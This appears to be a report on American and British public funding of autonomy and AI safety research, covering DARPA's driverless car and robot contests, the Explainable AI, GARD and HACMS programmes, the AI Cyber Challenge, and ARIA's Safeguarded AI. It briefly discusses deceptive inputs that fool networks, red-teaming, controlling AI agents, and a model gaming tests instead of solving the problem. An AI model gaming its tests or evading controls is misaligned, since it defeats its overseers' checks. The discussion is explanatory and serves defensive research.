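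### From the desert to Google

Google began its driverless car project in 2009 under Thrun. It hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, and Anthony Levandowski, whose team had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in 2004. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Urmson left and co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless lorries. Kyle Vogt, who had worked on a 2004 entry as a student at MIT, co-founded Cruise. General Motors bought its robotaxi business and later shut it down.

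The races also produced an important sensor. Team DAD, whose vehicle got stuck behind the football-sized rock in 2004, returned in 2005 with a spinning 64-beam laser scanner that covered all directions around the vehicle. Velodyne, the team founders' company, sold a later version to most of the teams that finished in 2007, and Google used it too. Google's cars located themselves by comparing laser readings with a detailed map that a car had recorded earlier, a technique that Thrun's group at Stanford had been developing.

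### Did the races speed things up?

DARPA told Congress in 2004 that, without the contest, there would probably not be much progress unless the government made a substantial new investment. Ten years after the first race, DARPA conceded that the contest's effects on the industry were not easy to quantify.

Dickmanns's work is the best evidence that driverless cars would have come without DARPA's contests. He had forecast the necessary computing power decades ahead, and his car drove at motorway speeds in ordinary traffic almost ten years before the desert race. *Vision for ground vehicles*, a review of two decades of this research, describes progress as governed by the tenfold growth in microprocessor performance every four or five years. The 2005 teams could also buy laser scanners and satellite positioning equipment off the shelf.

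But the same growth in computing did not persuade Daimler-Benz to keep pursuing full automation, even though it had one of the best research groups in the world as a partner. The races gave Google a public demonstration to point to and produced dozens of engineers who had built complete vehicles and knew one another's work.

Without the races, someone would probably have started a serious commercial project by the middle of the 2010s, when deep learning made it much easier to recognise cars and pedestrians in images. Google started in 2009, so the races may have brought commercial development forward by about five years. They probably brought driverless taxis forward by less, because the remaining problem was reliability. The six finishers in 2007 drove 360 miles in total, too few to show they were as safe as human drivers, who cause a little over one death per 100 million miles in the United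 States. A contest could show that a car was able to drive in a city, but companies had to spend many years and billions of dollars to show that it was safe. Waymo first opened fully driverless rides to the general public in 2020, in Phoenix.

In late 2026, driverless taxis operate commercially in parts of several American and Chinese cities. R&D World describes autonomous vehicles in cities including Austin, San Francisco and Shanghai, and says Waymo and Tesla are both pursuing robotaxi networks. Companies still limit the service to chosen areas, and most cities have none.

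The races steered research mostly towards a civilian industry, and the US Army got much less out of them. According to DARPA (2014), the longer-term aim had been vehicles that could replace people in hazardous military operations. Oshkosh, the company that owned TerraMax, moved its race technology into an army supply truck and demonstrated it in January 2006, but the armed forces came nowhere near Congress's goal for 2015.

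### The Robotics Challenge

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Radiation hampered workers trying to vent the reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. Gill Pratt, a programme manager at DARPA, thought that robots able to use doors, stairs and tools made for people might have limited the damage. DARPA launched the Robotics Challenge in 2012.

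As in 2007, DARPA combined prizes with contracts. It paid Boston Dynamics about $11 million to develop Atlas, a hydraulic robot with two arms and two legs, then lent copies to the teams whose software did best in a simulated contest in 2013. This let university groups compete without building a robot, just as speech researchers could compete without making their own recordings. DARPA also paid some teams to build their own robots, while others entered at their own expense.

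In the final, in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks:

- drive a small vehicle
- get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve
- cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
- do a surprise task, such as moving a plug from one socket to another
- cross rubble or clear a path through debris
- climb some stairs

People controlled the robots from a distance, but DARPA deliberately disrupted the radio link, so the robots had to do parts of the job without instructions. Three teams completed all eight tasks. DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean institute KAIST, finished fastest, in 44 minutes 28 seconds, and won $2 million. An Atlas robot came second.

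DRC-Hubo won partly by avoiding walking. It had wheels on its knees, so it could kneel and roll across flat floors without risking a fall. Many of its rivals fell, some while getting out of the vehicle and others while reaching for a door handle or a valve. DARPA had allowed safety ropes at the 2013 trials but not in the final, and the videos of robots collapsing became better known than the results.

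### Why no rescue robot industry followed

The finalists were expensive and fragile, and even the winner was far slower than a healthy person. These flaws alone might not have mattered, since the cars of 2005 were not fit to sell either, but hardly anyone wanted to buy a walking rescue robot. Serious nuclear accidents are rare, and the likely customers were a few governments and power companies. Simple tracked robots and drones could already inspect damaged buildings for much less money, and the operators at Fukushima had sent in tracked robots within weeks of the accident.

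In 2013 Google bought Boston Dynamics and Schaft, the Japanese team that won that year's DARPA trials. It sold Boston Dynamics in 2017 and closed Schaft in 2018.

Companies now spend far more on humanoid robots than DARPA did, but they want the robots for factories and warehouses, where a robot could work every day. Tesla and Figure in the United States and Unitree in China are among the best known. Electric motors and batteries have become cheaper and better. Engineers can train a robot to walk by trial and error in simulation, and neural networks that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements have replaced a lot of handwritten code. In 2024 Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas and introduced an electric one. Hyundai, the company's new owner, wants to use it in its car factories.

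Public money still helps fund humanoid robots, especially in China, where the government has made them an industrial priority. The Robotics Challenge trained engineers and paid for improvements to Gazebo, a free robot simulator. But current investment in humanoid robots depends so heavily on deep learning and cheap electric parts that it would probably have happened without DARPA's contest.

### Cars and rescue robots compared

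Driving technology was much closer to ready than rescue robotics. By 2004 computers had been driving on motorways for ten years, and a team could start with an ordinary car that already worked. DARPA noted that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing, so the teams were mostly competing on software. In the 2015 rescue robot contest, many robots could not reliably stay upright, so teams had to solve mechanical and software problems together.

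Both contests were easy to score, but the vehicle race was a better guide to what customers would want. Someone who can build a car that crosses a city safely has most of what a driverless taxi service needs. A robot that completes tasks its builders have practised may still be useless in a real disaster, where nobody knows the tasks in advance. DARPA sensibly tried to address this with a surprise task, but it was only one of the eight.

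Private demand probably mattered most. Driverless cars were far from safe enough for the public in 2007, and Google, not DARPA, paid for the years of work that followed, because taxis and deliveries are an enormous market. If armies had been the only buyers, the technology might well have stalled after the Urban Challenge.

DARPA has continued to run contests, including the Subterranean Challenge for teams of robots that map and search tunnels and caves, and the AI Cyber Challenge for software that finds and fixes security flaws.

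## American programmes for explainable, robust and secure systems

DARPA's driving races and rescue contests rewarded what machines could do. DARPA and the NSF have also paid researchers to make systems that people can rely on because they explain their decisions, resist deception or keep hackers out. These qualities are harder to demonstrate than self-driving, and most are harder to measure.

### The Explainable AI programme

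DARPA issued the call for its Explainable AI programme in 2016, and the four-year programme began in May 2017. By then deep learning was beating other methods in many fields, but nobody could easily find out why a network had given a particular answer. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the military users DARPA had in mind. Intelligence analysts received recommendations from programs that searched huge collections of data and raised many false alarms, and had to decide which recommendations to report. People who sent autonomous vehicles on missions needed to know when the vehicles were likely to fail.

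Early rule-based systems could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, but users often found that it explained little. Neural networks had no such rules to print. Gunning, who managed the programme, illustrated the problem with a graph on which the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were the hardest to explain. The graph was not based on measurements, but shared tests had given researchers little reason to make their programs understandable, and DARPA was now offering to pay them to do so.

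DARPA hired 11 teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology of explanation. The builders tried three approaches:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or trains a second network to describe the first one's decisions. The ideal result would be a label such as "cat" with the reasons attached: fur, whiskers and claws.
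- Interpretable models replace the network with something more structured, such as a list of rules with probabilities or a model of causes and effects.
- Model induction leaves the network alone. Researchers change its inputs, record how the outputs change, and build a simpler model of its behaviour.

Suppose a network gives a picture a 93 per cent chance of being a cat. If a researcher covers the ears, the figure drops to 60 per cent. Covering the whiskers lowers it to 85 per cent, and covering the sofa behind the cat lowers it only to 92. The explanation would highlight the ears. Model induction works on any program, even one whose inner workings are secret, but it only shows which parts of this picture mattered, not how the network used them.

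Charles River Analytics, an American company, looked for the places where a network represented ideas that people would recognise, then tested how the network's decisions changed when each idea was present or absent. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on driving and on the strategy game StarCraft II. They wanted explanations that took account of what the user already believed.

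### Measuring an explanation

Gunning and Aha write that a computer can't score an explanation, so researchers have to test it on people. The Florida team proposed measuring whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do next, did their own task better and trusted the system to the right degree. Each experiment was supposed to compare users who got full, partial or no explanations, plus a control group using the best ordinary system. The control group matters because an explainable system that is less accurate could leave its users worse off overall.

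The Explainable AI programme, like the speech tests, had an independent evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory. But in the first round each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment using the laboratory's template. Nobody could compare a Berkeley result on driving with another team's result on searching video, so no approach could win as clearly as statistical speech recognition had in 1988.

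These results are hard to interpret because more trust in an AI system can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. An analyst who corrects half of its mistakes, and otherwise follows it, gets 90 right. If the system then gives a convincing explanation for every answer, the analyst may stop catching mistakes and get only 80 right, yet rate the explanations as very helpful.

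AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment in which people matched research papers to suitable reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods were more confident, and most thought the highlights helped, but they made statistically worse decisions. The participants stood in for the conference organisers who normally do this job, so the effect on experts might differ.

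Gunning and others involved in the programme were fairly positive about it in a 2021 retrospective. They reported that explanations could help people understand an AI system and could change how far they trusted it. Explanations were especially useful when the system was wrong, and improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need them. These conclusions are believable, but they describe when explanations help, whereas DARPA had hoped for methods that would help reliably.

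Researchers still disagree about how to measure explainability. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in a study with 69 participants, argue that the usual test of whether people can predict an AI's behaviour can mislead researchers about whom an explanation helps. A right-or-wrong score, for example, treats a near miss the same as a wild guess. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow discussed the problem in a 2025 talk, "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", included in the seminar report *Explainability in Focus*. She returned to the original aims of 2016, which included giving people without much knowledge of AI an appropriate level of trust. Many studies instead use questionnaires and interviews to measure satisfaction, which is much easier.

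### From image classifiers to language models

Most of the programme's systems sorted images and video or controlled simulated vehicles and game characters. The large language models of 2025 and 2026 are much bigger, and they increasingly work as agents that take long series of actions. DARPA itself now doubts that the existing methods are enough. In *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda published in June, it states that interpretability methods "do not currently scale" and that many of them show only that some feature mattered. It also warns that automatic explanations can be fluent but false. Language models readily produce explanations in good English for any of their answers, so a convincing explanation is now easy to produce and even less informative to the user than it was in 2017.

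Some ideas from DARPA's programme have lasted. Researchers who study the inside of language models look for representations of recognisable concepts, then strengthen or suppress them to see what changes, much as the Charles River team did with smaller networks. But AI companies and nonprofits have done much of this work, and it would probably have happened without the programme. The programme's larger contribution was to establish explanation as a research subject and bring psychologists into it.

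### Defending against deceptive inputs

Researchers found in the 2010s that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify it. This is a concern for armies that rely on automatic recognition, and DARPA responded with a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, describes attackers who needed to know less and less about the system they were targeting, while their attacks got better at beating the defences. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, planned contracts for several teams to work on theory and defences, and one contract for testing them.

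GARD's most useful products were probably its test tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a platform where researchers can test a defence against known attacks under varied conditions to check that the results hold up. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that existed before GARD and that the programme paid to develop into something closer to a standard. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA planned to wind the programme down that year.

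Armory made it possible to compare defences, whereas the Explainable AI teams could not compare their explanations. But a score against known attacks is only an upper limit on how well a network will do against a determined opponent. A defended network that gets 70 per cent of images right under every attack in the test might get only 20 per cent right under a stronger one. Word error rate does not have this weakness, because callers are not trying to fool the transcription software, so a good result on a fair sample of telephone calls should hold for similar calls.

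DARPA named resistance to attack as a priority again in 2026, so GARD clearly did not solve the problem.

### Proving software correct

A few years before these programmes, DARPA had taken on the better-defined problem of protecting vehicles from hackers. Modern vehicles contain many connected computers, which hackers had shown they could break into remotely. The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme aimed to build vehicle software without the errors that hackers exploit.

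The programme relied on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Ordinary testing can't establish this for most programs because there are too many inputs to try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years. A proof covers all of them, but a program that meets its specification can still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

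Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, explain that researchers had only recently become able to verify programs complicated enough to be useful. Their main example is seL4, a small operating system core that Australian researchers had built and proved correct. It is fast enough for practical use and isolates the programs running on it from one another. If a hacker takes over a vehicle's camera software, seL4 can stop that software from interfering with the flight controls.

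DARPA first described the approach as "clean-slate", meaning that researchers would generate new code from formal specifications, but some of the most useful work was on existing vehicles. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, compares this work to strengthening old buildings against earthquakes. Engineers separated the parts of the software, verified the critical ones and left much of the rest alone. The teams used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In the final phase they used other vehicles to show that the method was not specific to those two.

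DARPA also hired professional hackers to attack the vehicles. They could take over the original quadcopter but not the rebuilt version, even though they had its source code. DARPA then gave them access to one of the helicopter's less critical computers, and they still could not reach the systems that kept it flying. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a formal proof, because other hackers might succeed, but it also tests things a proof leaves out, such as whether the specification covered the right dangers.

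HACMS is one of the clearer technical successes among these programmes. DARPA relied on a core that others had already built, and showed that ordinary engineers' vehicles could use it. Adoption has been slower. Fisher reports that a later defence law required the Pentagon to study the programme's tools, which suggests that Congress liked the results, but the law did not require the Pentagon to use them.

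DARPA is now trying to extend the approach to AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* describes CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning. Verifying AI is much harder than verifying flight software, because an engineer can specify exactly that no message from the camera may change the flight controls, but nobody can define a picture of a truck as exactly.

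### The AI Cyber Challenge

Verification prevents flaws in new or rebuilt software, but most of the world relies on old code that nobody will rewrite. In 2023 DARPA opened the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used free software. It worked with ARPA-H, the US health research agency modelled on DARPA, because hospitals also depend on such software. Entries had to work without human help and could use large language models. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in credits for their models.

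The organisers planted flaws in real C and Java programs, so they knew the right answers, just as the speech evaluators had correct transcripts. According to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that took part, teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and repairing it correctly. Speed and accuracy also counted.

Forty-two teams competed in the semi-final in August 2024, and seven went through. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. They also found a flaw in the database program SQLite that nobody had planted. In the final a year later, the seven systems had to search 54 million lines of code.

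| | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 | 43 (61%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The totals for the final come from Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. They combine all the teams' results, so no single system did this well. The two rounds also used different tasks, and the companies' language models improved a lot in the year between them, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the teams' own work.

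Team Atlanta, which included engineers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and the security company Theori won $1.5 million. DARPA's prizes over the whole contest totalled $29.5 million.

The results on real flaws were more uneven. CyberScoop reported that the systems repaired 11 in Java programs but none in C programs. Planted flaws are an imperfect sample of the mistakes programmers make, and nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

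The teams combined language models with older tools that examine a program's code or monitor it as it runs, according to Andrew Carney, who managed the contest. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, describes the final as the largest test yet of programs that find flaws by themselves, and reports that it showed both technical advances and unsolved problems.

DARPA also required finalists to agree to release their systems openly as a condition of the prizes, and four systems were available on the day of the results. It then set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important free software and worked with its maintainers. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total, so it had to help at least 20 projects to get the full amount. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 flaws by the time the scheme ended in March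 2026.

AI companies were already improving their models' programming skills for commercial reasons, so automatic flaw-finding would probably have arrived at about the same time without DARPA. DARPA's contest mainly affected who got the technology and what it was for. The rules rewarded fixing flaws as well as finding them, and they required open release, which let volunteers who maintain free software use the results without paying. A company selling security tools would have had less reason to encourage repairs or release its work openly.

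### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF's contribution was smaller and more traditional. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for basic research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn from data. The NSF published the call in February 2023, with deadlines that May and the following January. Its private partners were Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that puts a lot of money into reducing risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which passed the money on to researchers.

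NSF announced awards of $10.9 million, and ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Several were about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One team planned to combine reinforcement learning with formal specifications and what a machine perceives through its sensors.

Open Philanthropy could have paid the same professors directly, but going through the NSF gave it peer review and a call for proposals that every American computer science department would notice. Its money may well have persuaded the NSF to run a programme on this subject when it did. The projects had no common task, so there is no overall result to compare with those of the other programmes. A grant programme of this size mostly affects which problems a few dozen professors and students work on.

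### The 2025 Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which said that engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the models hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan told DARPA to work with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI systems, and to lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. According to Breaking Defense, the plan also called for AI hackathons in which outside experts look for weaknesses.

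Many people who worried about AI risk had expected much worse from the Trump administration. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that almost everyone its writer had spoken to was pleasantly surprised. But the plan only made recommendations, and the research still needed funding.

DARPA's programme is called AI Forge. In January 2026 the agency held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence bodies, which led to the June agenda. In the agenda, DARPA argues that companies neglect military needs because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some of the agenda's problems, such as stopping an AI agent from leaking information between levels of secrecy. It is less convincing for controlling AI agents in general, since companies can't sell agents that ignore their customers'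 instructions.

Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's first request for ideas. Each could submit one proposal, and the best would go to a "Pitch Day", after which officials would choose the winners. DARPA had talked of projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project in the first round and a 12-month term. Researchers also get access to companies' models and computing power, which may be worth more to a university than the money.

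In late August 2026 the website listed 129 participating universities and no active projects. GovSignals later posted a second set of challenges, which added a heading for verifying AI results that human experts cannot easily check, and promised to publish the next schedule on 23 October. More than a year after the Action Plan, DARPA had organised a large community and published two research agendas, but visible research was only beginning.

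The funding is modest, since twenty projects at the first-round limit would cost $30 million, about as much as the AI Cyber Challenge's prizes. Twelve months is also very short for interpretability, where DARPA's own agenda is to develop a new science of what causes a model's behaviour. The Explainable AI teams had four years. Short projects suit a field with a good test, because a team can quickly find out whether an idea works, but interpretability does not have such a test yet.

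### Which goals had a clear measure

No programme here had a measure quite as simple as word error rate, but some came much closer than others.

| Programme | Nearest equivalent to word error rate | How a team could score well and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Users' performance with and without explanations | Choose a task that suits its own explanations |
| GARD | Accuracy on deceptive inputs | Beat the known attacks and lose to a new one |
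| HACMS | Whether the critical code has a valid proof | Prove the wrong specification |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Share of planted flaws found and repaired | Miss the kinds of flaw that occur naturally |

HACMS and the AI Cyber Challenge had the clearest measures and the clearest successes, while Explainable AI had the vaguest measure and the most disputed results. GARD falls in between on both counts. This fits the idea that a good measure helps a programme succeed, but there are only four cases and at least two other explanations.

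Both successful programmes started when the technology they needed was almost ready. HACMS had a verified operating system core, and the AI Cyber Challenge had language models that improved every few months at others' expense. The Explainable AI programme was unlucky in its timing. The most important networks changed completely while it was running, and a perfect measure of explanations for image classifiers would not have prevented that.

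Clear measures are also easier to find for problems that people already understand. Researchers agree on what a software flaw is, and a program either has a given flaw or does not, but they disagree on what it means to understand a neural network's decision. Working out how to measure that understanding is therefore a large part of the research, and DARPA could not have solved the problem in 2017 just by demanding a single number. User satisfaction, the easiest number to collect, would probably have rewarded explanations that made people feel confident but decide badly.

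Still, DARPA could have asked its Explainable AI teams to work on the same few tasks to show which methods did better on them. The Federation of American Scientists has called for common tasks and standard benchmarks for explainability, and DARPA's 2026 agenda also calls for rigorous benchmarks. A future programme could copy the AI Cyber Challenge. An evaluator could train a model to have a known defect, such as a habit of giving bad advice on one subject, and count how many teams' tools find the cause. Planted defects may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the score could overstate how well the tools work, but every team would be working on the same problem.

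## British public funding for AI safety since 2024

Two British public funders are now working on how to build systems that people can rely on, a problem DARPA took on in its Explainable AI and HACMS programmes. ARIA, the agency modelled on DARPA, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. It dropped a large part of its plan within a year and a half because AI companies were moving faster than it had expected. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers.

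### A gatekeeper for AI

David Dalrymple, the software engineer who designed Safeguarded AI, thought the usual safety tests could find problems but never give much confidence that there were none. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) discusses two kinds of test. In one, evaluators put a fixed list of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers. In the other, known as red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour. Both leave out the questions nobody tried and the many ways users can connect a model to other software. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold under every plausible starting condition.

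He proposed a "gatekeeper", which would work roughly like this:

1. People and AI systems together write a mathematical model of the surroundings in which an AI system will operate, such as a power grid.
2. They write a safety specification, which states what counts as harm and how likely it may be.
3. An AI system produces a controller for the job, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification within the model.
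4. A small program, simple enough for people to verify, checks the proof. Only a controller that passes goes into use, and a more cautious backup takes over when the main one fails the check.

Dalrymple and his colleagues set out the same three ingredients, a world model, a specification and a verifier, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

Suppose an AI system flies an inspection drone that starts ten steps from a power line. In the model, wind and steering together carry the drone one step closer with probability 1/3 and one step further away with probability 2/3, over and over again. The specification requires the chance of ever touching the line to be below 1 in 500. Simulated flights cannot prove this, because nobody can simulate all of them. But the AI system can offer a score for each position, equal to ½ multiplied by itself *d* times, where *d* is the distance from the line in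 steps. The score at the line itself is 1. After the next step, the average score will be

1/3 × (½)^(d−1) + 2/3 × (½)^(d+1) = (½)^d

which is the same as before. The drone's starting score is (½)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and the average stays there. If the drone had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the line, those flights alone would bring the average up to at least 1 in 100, which is impossible. So the chance of touching the line is at most 1 in 1,024, and the controller passes.

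Finding such a score for a real system can be extremely hard, but checking it takes a little algebra, so the checker doesn't need to trust the AI system that found it. Mathematicians call this kind of score a supermartingale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project on these certificates under Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham.

The proof guarantees safety only if the model is accurate. If the wind is stronger than the model assumes and carries the drone closer half the time, the drone is certain to hit the line eventually, even though the proof is still mathematically correct. Dalrymple proposed that teams of people audit the models and that software monitor incoming data for signs that conditions no longer matched them. Specifications are also difficult to write. One of his examples limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the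 controller had done nothing, so the model also has to cover what would have happened without the AI.

### Three areas and a hoped-for agreement

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection. Scaffolding was meant to answer the objection that nobody can specify real-world safety mathematically. It covered theory, software, interfaces for human reviewers, and research by social scientists on who should decide which risks are acceptable. Machine learning was meant to answer the claim that a provably safe system could not compete with an ordinary one, and applications the claim that nobody would use one.

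ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million for the theory. It budgeted £14.2 million for three to six teams working on software and interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and set aside £18 million for machine learning. That left about £23 million of the £59 million for applications, the social scientists and everything else.

In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to begin work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, studied drug supply chains. Writing a good specification for an AI system requires understanding the business it will serve, so the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and looked for the places where a guaranteed AI system would be most useful.

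Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and companies would agree to. He described their choice as a game in which each player decides whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees until the world has defences against dangerous AI. He guessed that people currently expected this restricted approach to take 30 years of research and yield 3 per cent of the profit of unrestricted AI, which would give nobody a reason to wait. A successful programme might persuade them that it would take 13 years and yield 6 per cent. Players would then do best to hold back as long as the others did too. These numbers are assumptions and the game is very simple, but it explains why Dalrymple cared so much about a convincing demonstration. One working power grid controller would matter mainly as evidence that the whole approach was practical.

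### Why ARIA cancelled its largest award

ARIA planned to give the whole £18 million for machine learning to a single organisation. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required a British non-profit with very strong computer security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do it. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Proposals could include up to 40 pages on how the organisation would be run and up to ten on the research.

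ARIA set a deadline of 1 October 2025 and planned to tell applicants the result in mid-November, but it stopped the competition instead. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The winning organisation would have spent two years teaching AI systems to write models, specifications and proofs, and he now thought many of those abilities would "come online soon by default". He told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop straight away, and the chief executive agreed.

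Public funders rarely explain a cancellation by what would happen without their money. ARIA had required applicants to the competition to predict how much their own measures of success would improve through general progress in AI, and Dalrymple applied the same test to the award itself.

He was probably right about proofs. AI companies want models that write correct code, and models already on sale were getting better at writing code with proofs. In a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one verification language and 27 per cent in another. His argument is weaker for the part of the research that would have trained controllers for physical systems. A company that sells a general-purpose model has much less reason to develop a small neural network that can run a water system within a proven risk limit.

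The award was also supposed to create a secure, independent non-profit, which faster models from companies don't replace. ARIA wanted one mainly to keep powerful methods from leaking or being misused, which matters less if companies will sell access to similar abilities anyway. ARIA later wrote on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that events had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Still, Britain lost a possible home for this research that no AI company would have controlled, and the handful of teams that ARIA had already paid to develop full proposals lost their chance at the money.

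Dalrymple could stop the competition so quickly because ARIA gives its programme directors much the same freedom as DARPA gives its managers. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) also credits their fixed terms, typically three years with a possible two-year extension, with pushing them to cut work that isn't succeeding. The same freedom would have let Dalrymple abandon the award because of a bad forecast, and applicants would have had no better protection.

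### The revised plan

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as its director. That May she confirmed in *Safeguarded AI*, a rewritten version of the programme's thesis, that the £18 million had moved to the tools for modelling and verification. She also wrote that the programme had changed course partly because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper scheme had become less likely, and that it would try to make society more resilient instead.

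| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops the AI abilities | One new non-profit, with £18 million | AI companies |
| What ARIA mainly builds | Tools and specialised AI systems | A broader set of open-source tools |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Main route to lower risk | International agreement to use AI behind gatekeepers | Software and infrastructure that are harder to attack |

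ARIA's second plan did not need a new agreement between countries to be useful, because a verified component protects whoever installs it, even if nobody else does. But it is also more modest than the original scheme, which aimed to limit what powerful AI systems could do. Hardened software mainly limits the damage if someone misuses such a system or if one goes wrong.

Ammann mainly argues that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. Most verification tools were designed for a person working on one proof at a time. She wants a shared store of models, specifications and proofs in which many AI agents can work at once, each on its own copy, and combine the results later. The store would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof. People would then spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, because correct proofs would not remove a mistake there. She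 compares the store to the relational databases of the 1970s, which gave programmers a common way to store and query records, though this is a very ambitious comparison for a programme that ends in 2027.

ARIA will release the tools openly, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train their models. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Cheating a proof checker is much harder, because the proof has to cover every case. If companies do use the tools, ARIA would benefit from their progress, but public money would also help make commercial models better at reasoning.

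### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA also cancelled the next stage of funding for physical applications, though the existing teams could finish their work. In May 2026, it offered £20 million for cybersecurity in a new call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

The call starts from the advantage that attackers have today, which is that a defender has to protect every way in while an attacker needs only one. ARIA thinks this advantage results from how people build software, and that proofs could reverse it. If a program is proven to do only what its specification allows, and the specification is right, an attacker who sends it strange inputs will find nothing to exploit. The argument covers only attacks on code, which ARIA estimates account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. It leaves out stolen passwords, deceived employees, badly configured systems and tampered suppliers.

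Most software has no such proof because writing one takes too much labor. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the operating system core that HACMS used, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take almost 3,000 person-years. ARIA is funding research in the hope that AI systems can do most of the proof search and that a small checker will catch their mistakes.

Each funded team, called a blue team, works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, such as software that guards the edge of a network. A separate red team, which can see the blue team's work throughout, then has a week to try to break the component and write a report. In the last week the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. The call allowed £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each blue team, including up to about £200,000 of computing per cycle.

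As in HACMS, the attackers look for what the proof leaves out, which can include flaws in the compiler or chip that the program depends on. This differs from using red-teaming to show that a model is safe, which Dalrymple criticised in 2024. Short cycles also let ARIA raise its targets as the models improve, which should stop it from being caught out again by a two-year plan.

ARIA had expected to fund three to six blue teams. By November 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million, according to its programme page. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Companies also have commercial reasons to build verification tools, so ARIA will have to keep asking whether the new work it funds would happen anyway. Its funding will probably make the most difference for free, widely used software that has no single owner to pay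 for a proof.

### The Alignment Project

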